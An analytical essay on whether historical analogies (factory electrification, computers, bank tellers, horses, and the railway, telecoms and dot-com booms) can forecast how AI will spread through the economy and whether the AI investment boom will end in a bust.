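It has an advantage in construction, where most estimates are too low, so even a crude upward correction will usually help. Litsiou and colleagues quote Flyvbjerg and two co-authors, who write that large investments finished on time and within budget are "probably the exception rather than the rule".

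### Analogies in government

Governments rarely work through a reference class before making a decision. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine. Officials relied only on the port of Milford Haven in Britain, which they judged the most comparable site. The two ports may well have been very alike, but two researchers pointed out in 1986 that Milford Haven hadn't operated for long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground near there and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

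In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May collected cases in which American leaders chose or analysed analogies badly. They advised officials to separate what they know from what they presume, and to list the differences between past and present as well as the similarities. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) concluded that most American decisions early in the Vietnam War rested on forecasts from analogies, and that Korea and Munich were among the main sources.

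Some scholars think leaders choose a policy for other reasons and then find a past case to justify it. Others, including Khong, think analogies affect which options leaders consider and how they judge them.

The American occupation of Iraq in 2003 offers evidence for both views. In *Bad Analogical Reasoning and Post-War Operations in Iraq After 2003*, David and Prémont trace how the rebuilding of Germany after 1945 became the model for the occupation. President George W. Bush and his advisers were already describing the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a new Pearl Harbor. In January 2003 Bush put the Defense Department in charge of postwar Iraq. Secretary of State Colin Powell thought this was logical because the same had happened in Germany and Japan.

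The administration saw problems in more recent cases. Bush had seen the United Nations work slowly in Kosovo, and Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, recalled that dividing Afghanistan's ministries among allied governments was already causing confusion. Outside critics suggested Vietnam, or Britain's failed attempt to run Iraq in the 1920s, as analogies. Officials regarded only Germany and Japan as successes.

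An adviser on a flight to Baghdad that spring noticed that every colleague who was awake was reading about the occupations of Germany and Japan, and none about Iraq. Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation, then removed members of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public life, as the Allies had done with the Nazis. He also dissolved the Iraqi army. David and Prémont review studies that partly blame the German model for the occupation's mistakes.

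David and Prémont argue that officials believed in the analogy and weren't merely using it to win over the public. The reading on the plane supports this, since there was no public there to win over. Much of their other evidence comes from memoirs by people who had reputations to protect. The German model may also have appealed to officials because it suited a plan they already liked.

In either case, officials chose Germany and Japan as comparisons largely because those occupations had worked. Choosing cases that way is a poor way to learn how often occupations work or which conditions success depends on. Studies of bad decisions have a similar weakness. Neustadt and May looked mostly at failures, so their book can't show how often analogies mislead leaders, or whether the same leaders would have done better without them.

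### How far the findings apply to AI

How well these results carry over to AI depends on the question. A data centre is a construction project, so planners can compare its schedule with those of many others. Its total cost is harder to forecast this way, because much of the money goes on chips, which railways and bridges don't need. To forecast how AI will spread through hospitals, forecasters could look at how long hospitals took to adopt earlier computer systems, and ask people who helped install them.

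Forecasting what AI systems will be able to do is much harder. Green and Armstrong's most accurate experts had direct experience of a similar case, but nobody has lived through the arrival of machines that can do most human work. Their experts also chose from a short list of outcomes, one of which had already happened. There is no such list for a question like whether AI will transform society, and the answer may not be clear for decades.

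The few AI forecasts that can already be checked don't show a consistent bias. Ng's comparison with electricity led him to expect change too soon, while other forecasters expected it too late. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions such as elections and wars) typically expected an AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and specialists expected 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025.

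The tournament didn't test analogies against other methods, so it can't show that the outside view was to blame. But it suggests that skill at forecasting politics may not carry over to AI. Construction planners can improve their estimates by raising them, because they know the estimates are usually too low, but AI forecasters have no similar rule for adjusting theirs.

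## Will AI spread through the economy as electricity and computers did?

Electricity took about forty years to change most industries. Ng expected AI to change them as electricity had, but within several years. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity hardly rose until the 1920s. That delay is the main historical reason to think AI will take decades too, though whether it will happen again depends on what caused it.

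### What makes a technology general-purpose

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard account of general-purpose technologies in a 1995 paper. They used the term "innovational complementarities" for the way such a technology makes research more productive in the sectors that use it. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) quotes their example of the electric motor, which cut factories' energy bills and also let engineers design better factories.

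Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explained why such technologies can develop too slowly. A chipmaker earns more when hospital software improves, and the software company earns more when chips improve, but neither collects the other's gain. Both therefore invest less than would be best for the two together.

Timing is a further problem. *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Helpman and Trajtenberg, 1996) models an economy whose sectors adopt a new technology one after another. Each adoption starts a two-phase cycle, and sustained growth comes only at the end of the sequence. In models of this kind, the first phase is disappointing because people are busy developing what the technology needs to be useful.

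AI fits the definition of a general-purpose technology fairly well, but we can't infer from the definition how quickly it will spread. Other economists have put waterwheels, railways, lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering on the list, and David and Wright worry that the concept "may be getting out of hand". Even the two best-studied cases differ. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that American firms and households adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and that the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era.

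### How factories electrified

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo, the electric generator. In 1899 electric light had reached 3 percent of American homes, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took about two more decades to reach 50 percent.

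According to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), a factory in the early 1880s usually had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long metal shaft hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole building.

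Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Initially, they replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam upriver, but the work inside stayed the same.

During the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady used 43 motors this way. One department could stop without stopping the others, and a factory could have separate wings for separate jobs. Group drive typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but this barely lowered the cost of a product, because energy was only about 0.5 to 3 percent of that cost.

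"Unit drive" gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. It cost more to install because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times what group drive needed. But managers could now arrange machines in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the shafts had been. Roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting, so companies could put up lighter buildings, usually of one storey. They could also change one department's equipment without shutting down the entire plant.

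Engineers understood much of this early. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia, summarised manufacturers' reports that switching to electric motors often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. The firms that reported were probably those with good results, but they were seeing large gains some twenty years before the gains showed up nationally.

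The table uses Devine's figures, except that the electric share for 1919 comes from David and Wright. Both productivity columns are indexes, with 1879 set at 100.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | About 78% | 322 | 75 |

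Output per hour rose by 14 percent in the first of these decades, 12 percent in the second and 72 percent in the third. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose by half. It fell partly because many factories had added motors to their old equipment without replacing it.

David and Wright give two reasons for the delay. Electricity prices fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large power stations and connected their networks. The bigger obstacle was that the old factories still worked, and knocking them down to rearrange the machines made no financial sense. The new layouts therefore spread when companies built new plants, as many did in the 1920s. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine that kept its line shafts until 1962.

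Electricity was only one cause of the surge. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and soon after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. Firms hired more carefully and workers changed jobs less often. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but that cause could have been expensive labour, which was as widespread as cheap power. David's own estimate links only about half of the acceleration to the growth in electric motors.

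Computers followed a similar path, but the productivity gains didn't last as long. American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessors and five years after David's paper, then fell back about a decade later. Both of the leading precedents therefore show a delay before the gains, but the length of the delay differed.

### The productivity J-curve

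Part of the delay may be an artefact of how statisticians measure output. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) point out that a new general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment that national accounts record badly, such as training staff and redesigning how people work. As a result, measured productivity growth is too low while firms are making these investments and too high later, when the investments pay off.

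A hypothetical company has 100 workers who each make one unit of goods a year. In year 1 it moves 10 of them from production to working out how to use AI. Their work is worth 10 units, the value of the goods they would have made, but statisticians don't count it. In year 2 the new methods start to help, and in year 3 all 100 workers are back in production.

| Year | Goods sold | Uncounted investment | Measured output per worker | Full output per worker |
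|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 95 | 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 115 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

In year 1, measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the workers produce as much value as before. In year 3, it jumps by 21 percent, while the full measure rises by about 10 percent. A plot of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. Measures that compare output with both capital and labour have another problem in the later years. They leave out the new methods as an input, so what those methods contribute to output is counted as productivity.

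Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent above the official level, after correcting for hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software. They infer the size of that investment from companies' share prices, so overpriced shares would make it look larger than it was.

Flat statistics don't prove that AI has failed, as the J-curve explains, or that it is working. If the 10 workers had spent two years on a project that failed, the company's accounts for year 1 would look the same.

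### Two arguments that diffusion will decide

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the countries that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it most widely, which may not be those that invent it or dominate its most glamorous industry. Before the First World War, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because the United States trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, who brought machine tools and interchangeable parts into one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan was ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but the United States used computers more widely.

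On this view, a government worried about AI should care less about who currently has the best model and more about how many hospitals and small manufacturers employ someone who can use one. Ding's mechanism is plausible, and he compares it with a rival explanation. But he has only three industrial revolutions to study, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and abundant natural resources, which may also help explain its rise.

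Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" argument is about how quickly AI will spread through the economy. They divide the process into four stages and expect the last, in which organisations and laws adapt, to take longest. In Narayanan's programming example, the first stage is the language model, the second is an AI code editor, the third is individuals making simple apps, and the fourth may be software personalised for each user. He stresses the gap between models and products, because a model's test scores don't show whether products built on it are useful.

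On a given day, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's free users and 7 percent of its paying users chose its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Narayanan, quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, takes this as evidence that changing people's habits is the real bottleneck. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and let the software choose the model, Altman reported that those shares had soon risen to 7 and 24 percent. Some of the lag came from a confusing menu, which a product change fixed within days. That kind of change won't remove a hospital's approval process, but the example doesn't show that habits are always slow to change.

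In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the word "normal" misled some readers and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They wanted to offer an alternative to treating AI as an exception to everything known about technology, and didn't mean that adapting to it would be easy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework as correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity".

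That qualification is a large concession. The people who disagree with Narayanan mostly expect a discontinuity, and a framework that holds until one arrives can't be used to predict whether one will. Narayanan separately argues that even AI capable of improving itself would have to pass through the slow stages of adoption.

The critical essay *ai is not normal technology* says that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that it doesn't follow that AI belongs with past technologies. This is correct, because a slow start would fit either a normal technology or the early years of an abnormal one. Yet the version on the author's own site, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong if the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The author's larger concern is that AI might change what it means to be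 human more than any earlier technology did, and someone could share that concern while still accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable for jobs.

### How fast AI is spreading

Individuals have taken up AI very quickly. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025, less than three years after its release. Firms have been slower. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey of businesses, the share that reported using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures cited in August 2026 by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, and the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *AI and Employment*.

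At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI by about 2031. Factory electrification took from the early 1880s until about 1919 to reach half. But the Census Bureau counts a company as using AI even if only one department drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas Devine's figures give the share of all driving power that came from motors. Under the Bureau's definition, a factory in 1909 with one motor and a hall full of shafts would have counted as an adopter, so AI's lead over electricity is probably smaller than it looks.

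*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Studies show much larger gains from AI on single tasks than in final output. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by around 15 percent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match. People still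 have to decide what to build, check it and find users.

Crocker's manufacturers were at a similar point in 1901, with good results in particular places and nothing visible in the national figures. The resemblance is suggestive, but a technology with modest benefits would produce the same pattern. A better test would compare companies that have reorganised their work around AI with similar companies that have only bought subscriptions. If the dynamo is the right precedent, the first group should pull ahead. David and Wright found something similar for electricity in the 1920s, when the industries that electrified most also tended to gain most in output per unit of capital.

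### What is different about AI

AI reaches its users over existing networks and devices, so it avoids one of the two causes of delay that David and Wright identified, a lack of infrastructure. The other cause, that existing methods still work, also applies to AI. Electrification was slow even though factories could generate their own power without a grid. Between 1899 and 1909, firms' own generators supplied 60 to 70 percent of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing.

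David saw a reason computers might spread even more slowly than electric motors did. When a factory wears out, its owner has an occasion to rebuild. A company's procedures and records don't wear out in the same way, so nothing forces the company to replace them. On the other hand, rewriting a procedure costs far less than putting up a building.

A more serious weakness in the comparison is that AI could save on labor, a much larger cost than the energy used in manufacturing. When a manufacturer swapped a steam engine for a motor and changed nothing else, the gain was small because energy was at most about 3 percent of the cost of the product. Wages and other pay make up more than half of national income in the United States. If an AI system could take over a clerk's work using the clerk's existing software, the employer might save a lot without redesigning anything. That would remove much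 of the reason for the long delay seen with electricity. Most employers can't do this yet because present systems need too much checking and correction, and the law often requires a person to take responsibility. Both obstacles could change, and the history of electricity doesn't show how quickly.

AI may also speed up its own development, which electric motors could do only very indirectly. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February, though people still supervise that work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says that OpenAI has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research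 tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Both companies made these measurements themselves, and both have an interest in seeming close to a breakthrough. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. More than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

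Outside researchers have found that AI agents are better at engineering than at judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the original authors may have been strict judges because they had already answered the questions their own way. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technologist Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

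The overall pace of progress is a rough check on whether AI is already making AI research much faster. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The latest models are close to that trend, so the index shows no large speedup yet. But AI's help may be keeping progress steady as further gains become harder.

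If the companies are right and research does speed up, better models would arrive sooner. AI companies would use them at once, because they need nobody's permission to change how they write code. A hospital would still have to test them, train its staff and sort out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan is right that faster research doesn't automatically shorten those steps. But he needs the stronger claim that no improvement in the models could shorten them much, which is harder to believe because AI systems might eventually do some of the testing and staff training themselves. Ding's argument is also weakest here, because a lead in models could matter more than a lead in chemicals did if each model helped its owner build the next.

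### Bank tellers or horses?

People who expect workers to adapt to AI often cite bank tellers. In *Toil and Technology*, James Bessen (2015) found that cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban American branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent. The total number of tellers didn't fall, and tellers spent less time counting money and more time dealing with customers. Looser rules on where banks could operate also contributed to the growth in branches.

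After Bessen wrote about bank tellers, customers began banking on their phones and needed branches less, and the number of American tellers fell from a peak of around 600,000 to under 400,000 by the early 2020s.

Pessimists prefer to compare workers with horses. *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2015) notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railways spread. Trains took over long journeys, but a larger economy needed more hauling on farms and in towns. Then the petrol engine took over that work, and by 1960 only about 3 million animals were left.

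The histories of bank tellers and horses are more alike than the people who cite them usually admit. In both, one machine took over part of the work and demand for the rest grew, and then a later machine took over much of what remained. But tellers who lost their jobs could learn other work, while horses had little to offer except their strength.

Economists sometimes reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning work in which they fall least far behind the machines. That is true, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay a living wage. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, yet by 1960 the most useful work many of them could do was worth less than the cost of feeding them. Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by owning shares and voting for taxes that redistribute income, but that would support them without necessarily giving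 them work.

Which precedent fits AI better depends on whether it learns the new work as quickly as people move into it. If a translator who becomes an editor of machine translations can expect years of decent pay before AI edits just as well, the teller's first two decades are the better guide. The horse is the better guide if AI catches up within months and costs less. Economists could test this by following people who leave the jobs most exposed to AI and seeing whether their pay falls as the models improve.

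The record is still too short to show whether AI will spread through the economy as electricity and computers did. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, find that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is 19 percent below that of their peers. That could be an early sign of replacement, or employers may be hiring fewer beginners while they decide what they want beginners to do. The pay of those young people in the jobs they find instead would be more informative than the size of the gap.

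## Is the AI investment boom like the railway and internet booms?

A technology can transform an economy and still ruin the investors who paid for it. Electricity took decades to raise productivity much, and investors who borrow to build usually can't wait that long. According to Fortune (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank's research institute thought in July 2026 that AI's productivity gains were probably still years away. Meanwhile, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

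People who call the AI boom a bubble like the railway boom may mean that AI shares will crash, that the technology will fail, or that it won't change society much. The history of earlier booms supports the first claim far better than the other two.

### Britain's railway mania

In the early 1840s Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and the best lines paid good dividends. Investors rushed to fund more. In 1846 alone, Parliament passed 272 acts authorising about 9,500 miles of line. Spending on construction peaked in 1847 at around 7 percent of national income. The $725 billion of AI investment planned for 2026 is a little over 2 percent of American output.

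Most of the money came from shareholders, many of whom had promised more than they had. A buyer typically paid a deposit of about a tenth of a share's price and owed the rest whenever the company called for it. Someone with £100 could sign up for £1,000 of shares, hoping to sell before the calls came. When the companies began building, they called for the rest, and shareholders had to sell to raise cash. Railway shares fell 51 percent from their 1845 peak, according to Teleborsa's *Dalle ferrovie all'AI* (2026), an Italian news report on a Deutsche Bank study of past technologies. The novelist Charlotte Brontë was among those who lost money.

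The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argues in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have foreseen this. Reliable figures available at the time showed that there wouldn't be enough traffic to produce the profits they expected. They ignored the figures for several years, until the lines opened and revenue fell short.

Companies never built about a third of the authorised railway lines, but they built about 6,000 miles, more than half the length of Britain's present network. Passenger numbers roughly doubled between 1845 and 1850.

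Odlyzko has also studied an earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s. It was wildly speculative too, but by the mid-1840s its investors had generally done well. The same technology in the same country therefore gave investors opposite results within about ten years. The first big lines joined cities that already had plenty of traffic between them, while many of the later ones competed with existing lines or served much smaller towns. So anyone who compares AI to railways also has to estimate how much unmet demand for AI is left.

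### The American boom that ended in 1873

American railway companies relied much more on bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, and sold many of them in Europe. Between 1868 and 1873 they laid about 33,000 miles of track, often where few people lived. They expected settlers to follow the track and ship enough freight to pay the bondholders.

The Northern Pacific was an extreme case, with a route from Lake Superior to the Pacific that ran mostly through land settlers had barely reached. Jay Cooke's bank, one of the most respected in the country, had agreed to sell the railway's bonds. When buyers became scarce, the bank kept lending to the railway from its own funds, and in September 1873 it ran out of cash and closed. The New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days. In the depression that followed, 89 of the country's 364 railways went bankrupt.

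This is the boom that makes Liaquat Ahamed nervous about AI. It did so much damage because banks had lent the money. When an investment halves in value, a shareholder is poorer, but a bank may be unable to repay its depositors, who then try to withdraw their money all at once.

The railway track stayed in use, and the US network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to 93,000 in 1880 despite the depression. The Northern Pacific went bankrupt in 1875 but completed its main line in 1883.

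### Telecoms and dot-coms

The boom of the late 1990s was two booms. Dot-com companies sold shares and spent the money on websites, staff and advertising. Telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable, and after a 1996 law opened the American market to more competition, they invested about $500 billion in five years, much of it borrowed.

Many telecoms companies had badly misjudged demand. WorldCom, one of the largest, helped spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Doubling every 100 days multiplies traffic by nearly 2,000 in three years, while doubling once a year multiplies it by 8. By 2002, well under a tenth of the new fibre was carrying traffic.

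Equipment makers hid the problem by lending customers the money to buy their products, a practice called vendor financing. Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telecoms company that used some of the money to buy Lucent's equipment. Those purchases looked like demand until Winstar went bankrupt in 2001.

WorldCom collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. Global Crossing, which had laid undersea cables, also failed, and a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 78 percent from its peak. But the recession of 2001 was short and mild, partly because banks had lost much less than the telecoms companies' shareholders and bondholders.

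New owners took over the cables. GARP, an association of risk managers, points out that the assets of the firms that laid the fibre became the telecom industry. The number of internet users rose from around 400 million in 2000 to around a billion in 2005. Amazon's shares lost more than 90 percent of their value in the crash, but the company survived and is now one of the biggest spenders in the AI boom.

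### Perez's two phases

The economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from histories like these in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since 1771, each lasting roughly half a century. In her theory, each begins with an "installation" phase, when financiers invest heavily in the new infrastructure. This normally leads to a frenzy and then a crash about halfway through the revolution. Governments then tend to write new rules. In the "deployment" phase, companies use the infrastructure across the economy and the benefits spread widely.

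One criticism of Perez's theory is that its dates can change to fit events. She first treated the crash of 2000 as the turning point of the computer revolution. After a worse crash in 2008, before any golden age had arrived, she described the two together as a "double bubble". She may be right, but a theory this flexible is very hard to test with only five revolutions to study.

The theory's prediction for AI also depends on whether AI counts as a new revolution. Perez regards AI as part of the computer revolution, which should be past its frenzy by now. Someone who thinks AI is a sixth revolution would conclude that its big crash is still to come.

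### How often booms end in a bust

Gildea found that about three quarters of some 200 building booms went bust. Warren and Gildea report that share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. That median covers only the booms that went bust, so shares fell by 58 percent or more in at least half of three quarters, or three eighths, of all the booms. Those are poor odds for an investor, but not as bad as they seem when people quote the two figures together.

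The three-quarters figure depends on what counts as a bust, which Warren and Gildea's short summary doesn't define. If a fall of 20 percent were enough, many ordinary industries would have had a bust at some point. The figure also depends on what counts as a boom. A buildout that paid off steadily, without a frenzy or a collapse, is less likely to be remembered as a boom, and leaving out such cases would make the failure rate look too high. The 200 cases also aren't fully independent, because one recession can end several booms at once.

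Deutsche Bank's research institute chose its cases differently in a study that Teleborsa reported on 1 December 2026. The study follows the shares of companies tied to 19 major technologies, from railways and the telegraph to smartphones and AI. Of the 18 earlier technologies, 8 went through a "shakeout", meaning a steep fall in prices while companies left the industry. Laplace's rule gives the next case a 0.45 chance of a shakeout, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 0.27 to 0.63.

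That is well below Gildea's three quarters, but the two studies don't necessarily disagree. A shakeout requires companies to disappear, and prices can fall a long way without that. The bank also limited itself to technologies that changed the world, while Gildea's cases include British bicycle making. The bank's list can't show how often an exciting technology disappoints, because nearly everything on it succeeded. Putting AI on the list assumes that it will succeed too.

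The list is much better evidence that successful technologies can be terrible investments. Teleborsa gives these falls from the peak:

| Technology | Fall in share prices |
|---|---|
| Radio, after 1929 (adjusted for inflation) | 97% |
| Internet, after 2000 | 92% |
| Piston-engine aviation | 90% |
| Mobile phones | 66% |
| British railways, after 1845 | 51% |
| Smartphones | 23% |
| Personal computers | 12% |

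According to the bank, nearly all these shakeouts needed a trigger, such as a recession or a credit squeeze, beyond investors' enthusiasm for the technology. Radio shares collapsed along with the rest of the market in 1929. Mobile phone companies had run up debts buying licences for 3G networks.

The bank also found that shares tied to seven computing technologies, from the mainframe to the smartphone, typically beat the wider market by 10 to 28 percent in each of their first five years. Their lead peaked 5.42 years after the technology took off, and by the tenth year they had lost half of it. If AI took off when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its shares' lead would peak in spring 2028 on the same path. AI shares beat the market by 52.5 percent in the first year, 24.2 percent in the second and 28 percent in the third, then lagged it by 19.3 percent in the fourth.

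Planning around spring 2028 would be a mistake, because the date rests on seven cases and on the bank's choice of starting points. According to newmoney's *Deutsche Bank*, a Greek report that draws on CNBC, "take-off" is when the market notices a possible commercial turning point. Historians could reasonably disagree by a year or more about when that happened for the mainframe. AI's lead over the market may also have already peaked, before the recent fall.

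Deutsche Bank lists five warning signs that came before past peaks, and three of them are present for AI. AI shares doubled within two years and beat the market by 50 percentage points over the same period. American shares as a whole are more expensive relative to the past ten years of profits than at any time except the peak of 2000. The two missing signs are a doubling in the number of listed companies in the field within three years and a widening lead of the largest companies over the rest. Four or five of the signs were present before the crashes of 1929 and 2000. But the bank picked these signs knowing how the earlier cases had ended, so they probably fit the past better than they will predict the future. The bank treats them as measures of vulnerability and doesn't use them to time a crash.

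AI-linked companies made up about 37 percent of the value of the 100 largest American companies in 2025 and still make up about 30 percent. Of the other technologies in the study, only railways had a larger share, at close to 80 percent in the nineteenth century. The next largest share was almost 20 percentage points below AI's. A crash may be no more likely for AI than for earlier technologies, but it would hurt far more people's savings.

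### Is AI building ahead of demand?

The railway and telecoms companies built ahead of demand, but so far AI companies haven't. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a source cited by Reuters (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Share prices were also less extreme than in the dot-com years, at least at the start of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Cisco, the leading equipment maker of the earlier boom, sold for over 200 times its yearly earnings at one point in 2000, while Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, was selling for less than 50 times.

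But Warren and Gildea calculate that over the next two years, revenue has to grow 64 percent a year, or about 2.7 times in total, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to building. Growth of 40 percent a year, which is extremely good by ordinary standards, would only roughly double revenue and would cover about 73 percent of the cost. Warren and Gildea note that companies can still cancel chips they have ordered but not received. A railway company with half its track laid couldn't cut its spending so easily.

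The 143 percent figure also needs careful interpretation, because AI developers rent many of the data centres and pay part of the rent with money from investors. The rent is real revenue for the data centres' owners, but it doesn't prove that the people using AI will pay enough to keep the developers in business.

Economic growth could slow even if the AI boom succeeds. George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank argued in September 2025 that AI spending would have to stay "parabolic" to keep adding to American growth, and he thought this highly unlikely, according to Fortune (2025). Growth depends on how much spending increases, rather than on its level. Spending by the four largest companies was set to rise from about $410 billion to $725 billion in 2026, an increase of $315 billion. If they spend $725 billion again in 2027, the increase will be zero. His warning was early, since spending kept climbing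 for at least another year, but spending will still stop adding to growth if it levels off.

### Debt and circular deals

The AI boom initially looked quite unlike the American railways of 1873, because a few very profitable companies paid for much of it themselves. In September 2025, Deutsche Bank still considered the balance sheets of the leading technology companies healthier than those of the leading dot-com companies (Fortune, 2025).

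This difference has shrunk. By late November 2026, Warren and Gildea were listing outside money, much of it debt, among the traits that AI shares with past busts. Deutsche Bank also considers financing conditions the main thing to watch, because the AI industry is borrowing more. The US central bank has recently started raising interest rates. Innes (2026), in *Deutsche Bank's 2027 Outlook*, reports that the bank expects higher rates and enormous financing needs to trouble markets next year. A company that pays for data centres out of profits can wait if revenue comes late, but one that has borrowed may have to refinance at a bad time. As in 1873, how much this harms everyone else depends on whether the lenders can absorb a loss.

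Vendor financing has also come back in a new form. In September 2025 Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of the largest users of its chips. The next month AMD, a rival chipmaker, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of its shares if OpenAI bought enough of its chips. Lucent lent money, whereas Nvidia would own part of OpenAI. An investor can't demand repayment as a lender can, so such deals are less likely to push a customer into bankruptcy. But as with Lucent's loans, some sales depend on the seller's own money, which makes those sales a poorer guide to demand.

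### Chips wear out sooner than track

The optimistic comparison is weakest on what a bust would leave behind. Jeff Bezos's argument about fibre relied on the cable lasting for decades. The cable's capacity even grew over time, because engineers found ways to send more data down the same strand by changing the equipment at each end. An AI chip may be worth using for only a few years before it fails or a newer one does the same work with much less electricity.

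Reported profits depend heavily on how long a company assumes its chips will last. As an invented example, suppose a company buys chips for $60 billion and earns $15 billion a year from them after paying for electricity and staff. If its accountants spread the cost over six years, they charge $10 billion a year and report a yearly profit of $5 billion. If the chips last only three years, the yearly cost is $20 billion and the company is actually losing $5 billion a year. The company receives the same cash in the first three years either way, so an investor who looks only at those years' results may not notice the problem.

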